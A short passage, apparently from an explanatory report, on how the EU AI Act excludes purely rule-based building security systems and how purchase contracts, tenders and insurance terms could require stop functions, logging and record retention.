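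Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec explain that the AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, but not those that only apply rules someone wrote. A hand-written rule that locks a corridor after 90 seconds therefore falls outside the Act, even though it can trap the same people as a lock triggered by a learned score.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. The European Commission notes that organisations may choose to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements even when they do not have to, for reasons such as liability and corporate governance. Operators of critical infrastructure can demand compliance in a tender without revealing their status. An ordinary owner could copy the requirements for a stop function, automatic logs and six months' retention into the purchase contract. This works only if the owner can test the functions and has a remedy when they fail, such as the right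 to cancel that the Evolv settlement gave some schools.

Insurers could have a similar influence by making cover depend on logs or override tests. A brief search found no published insurance terms that do this for building security platforms, so an owner would have to ask their insurer.
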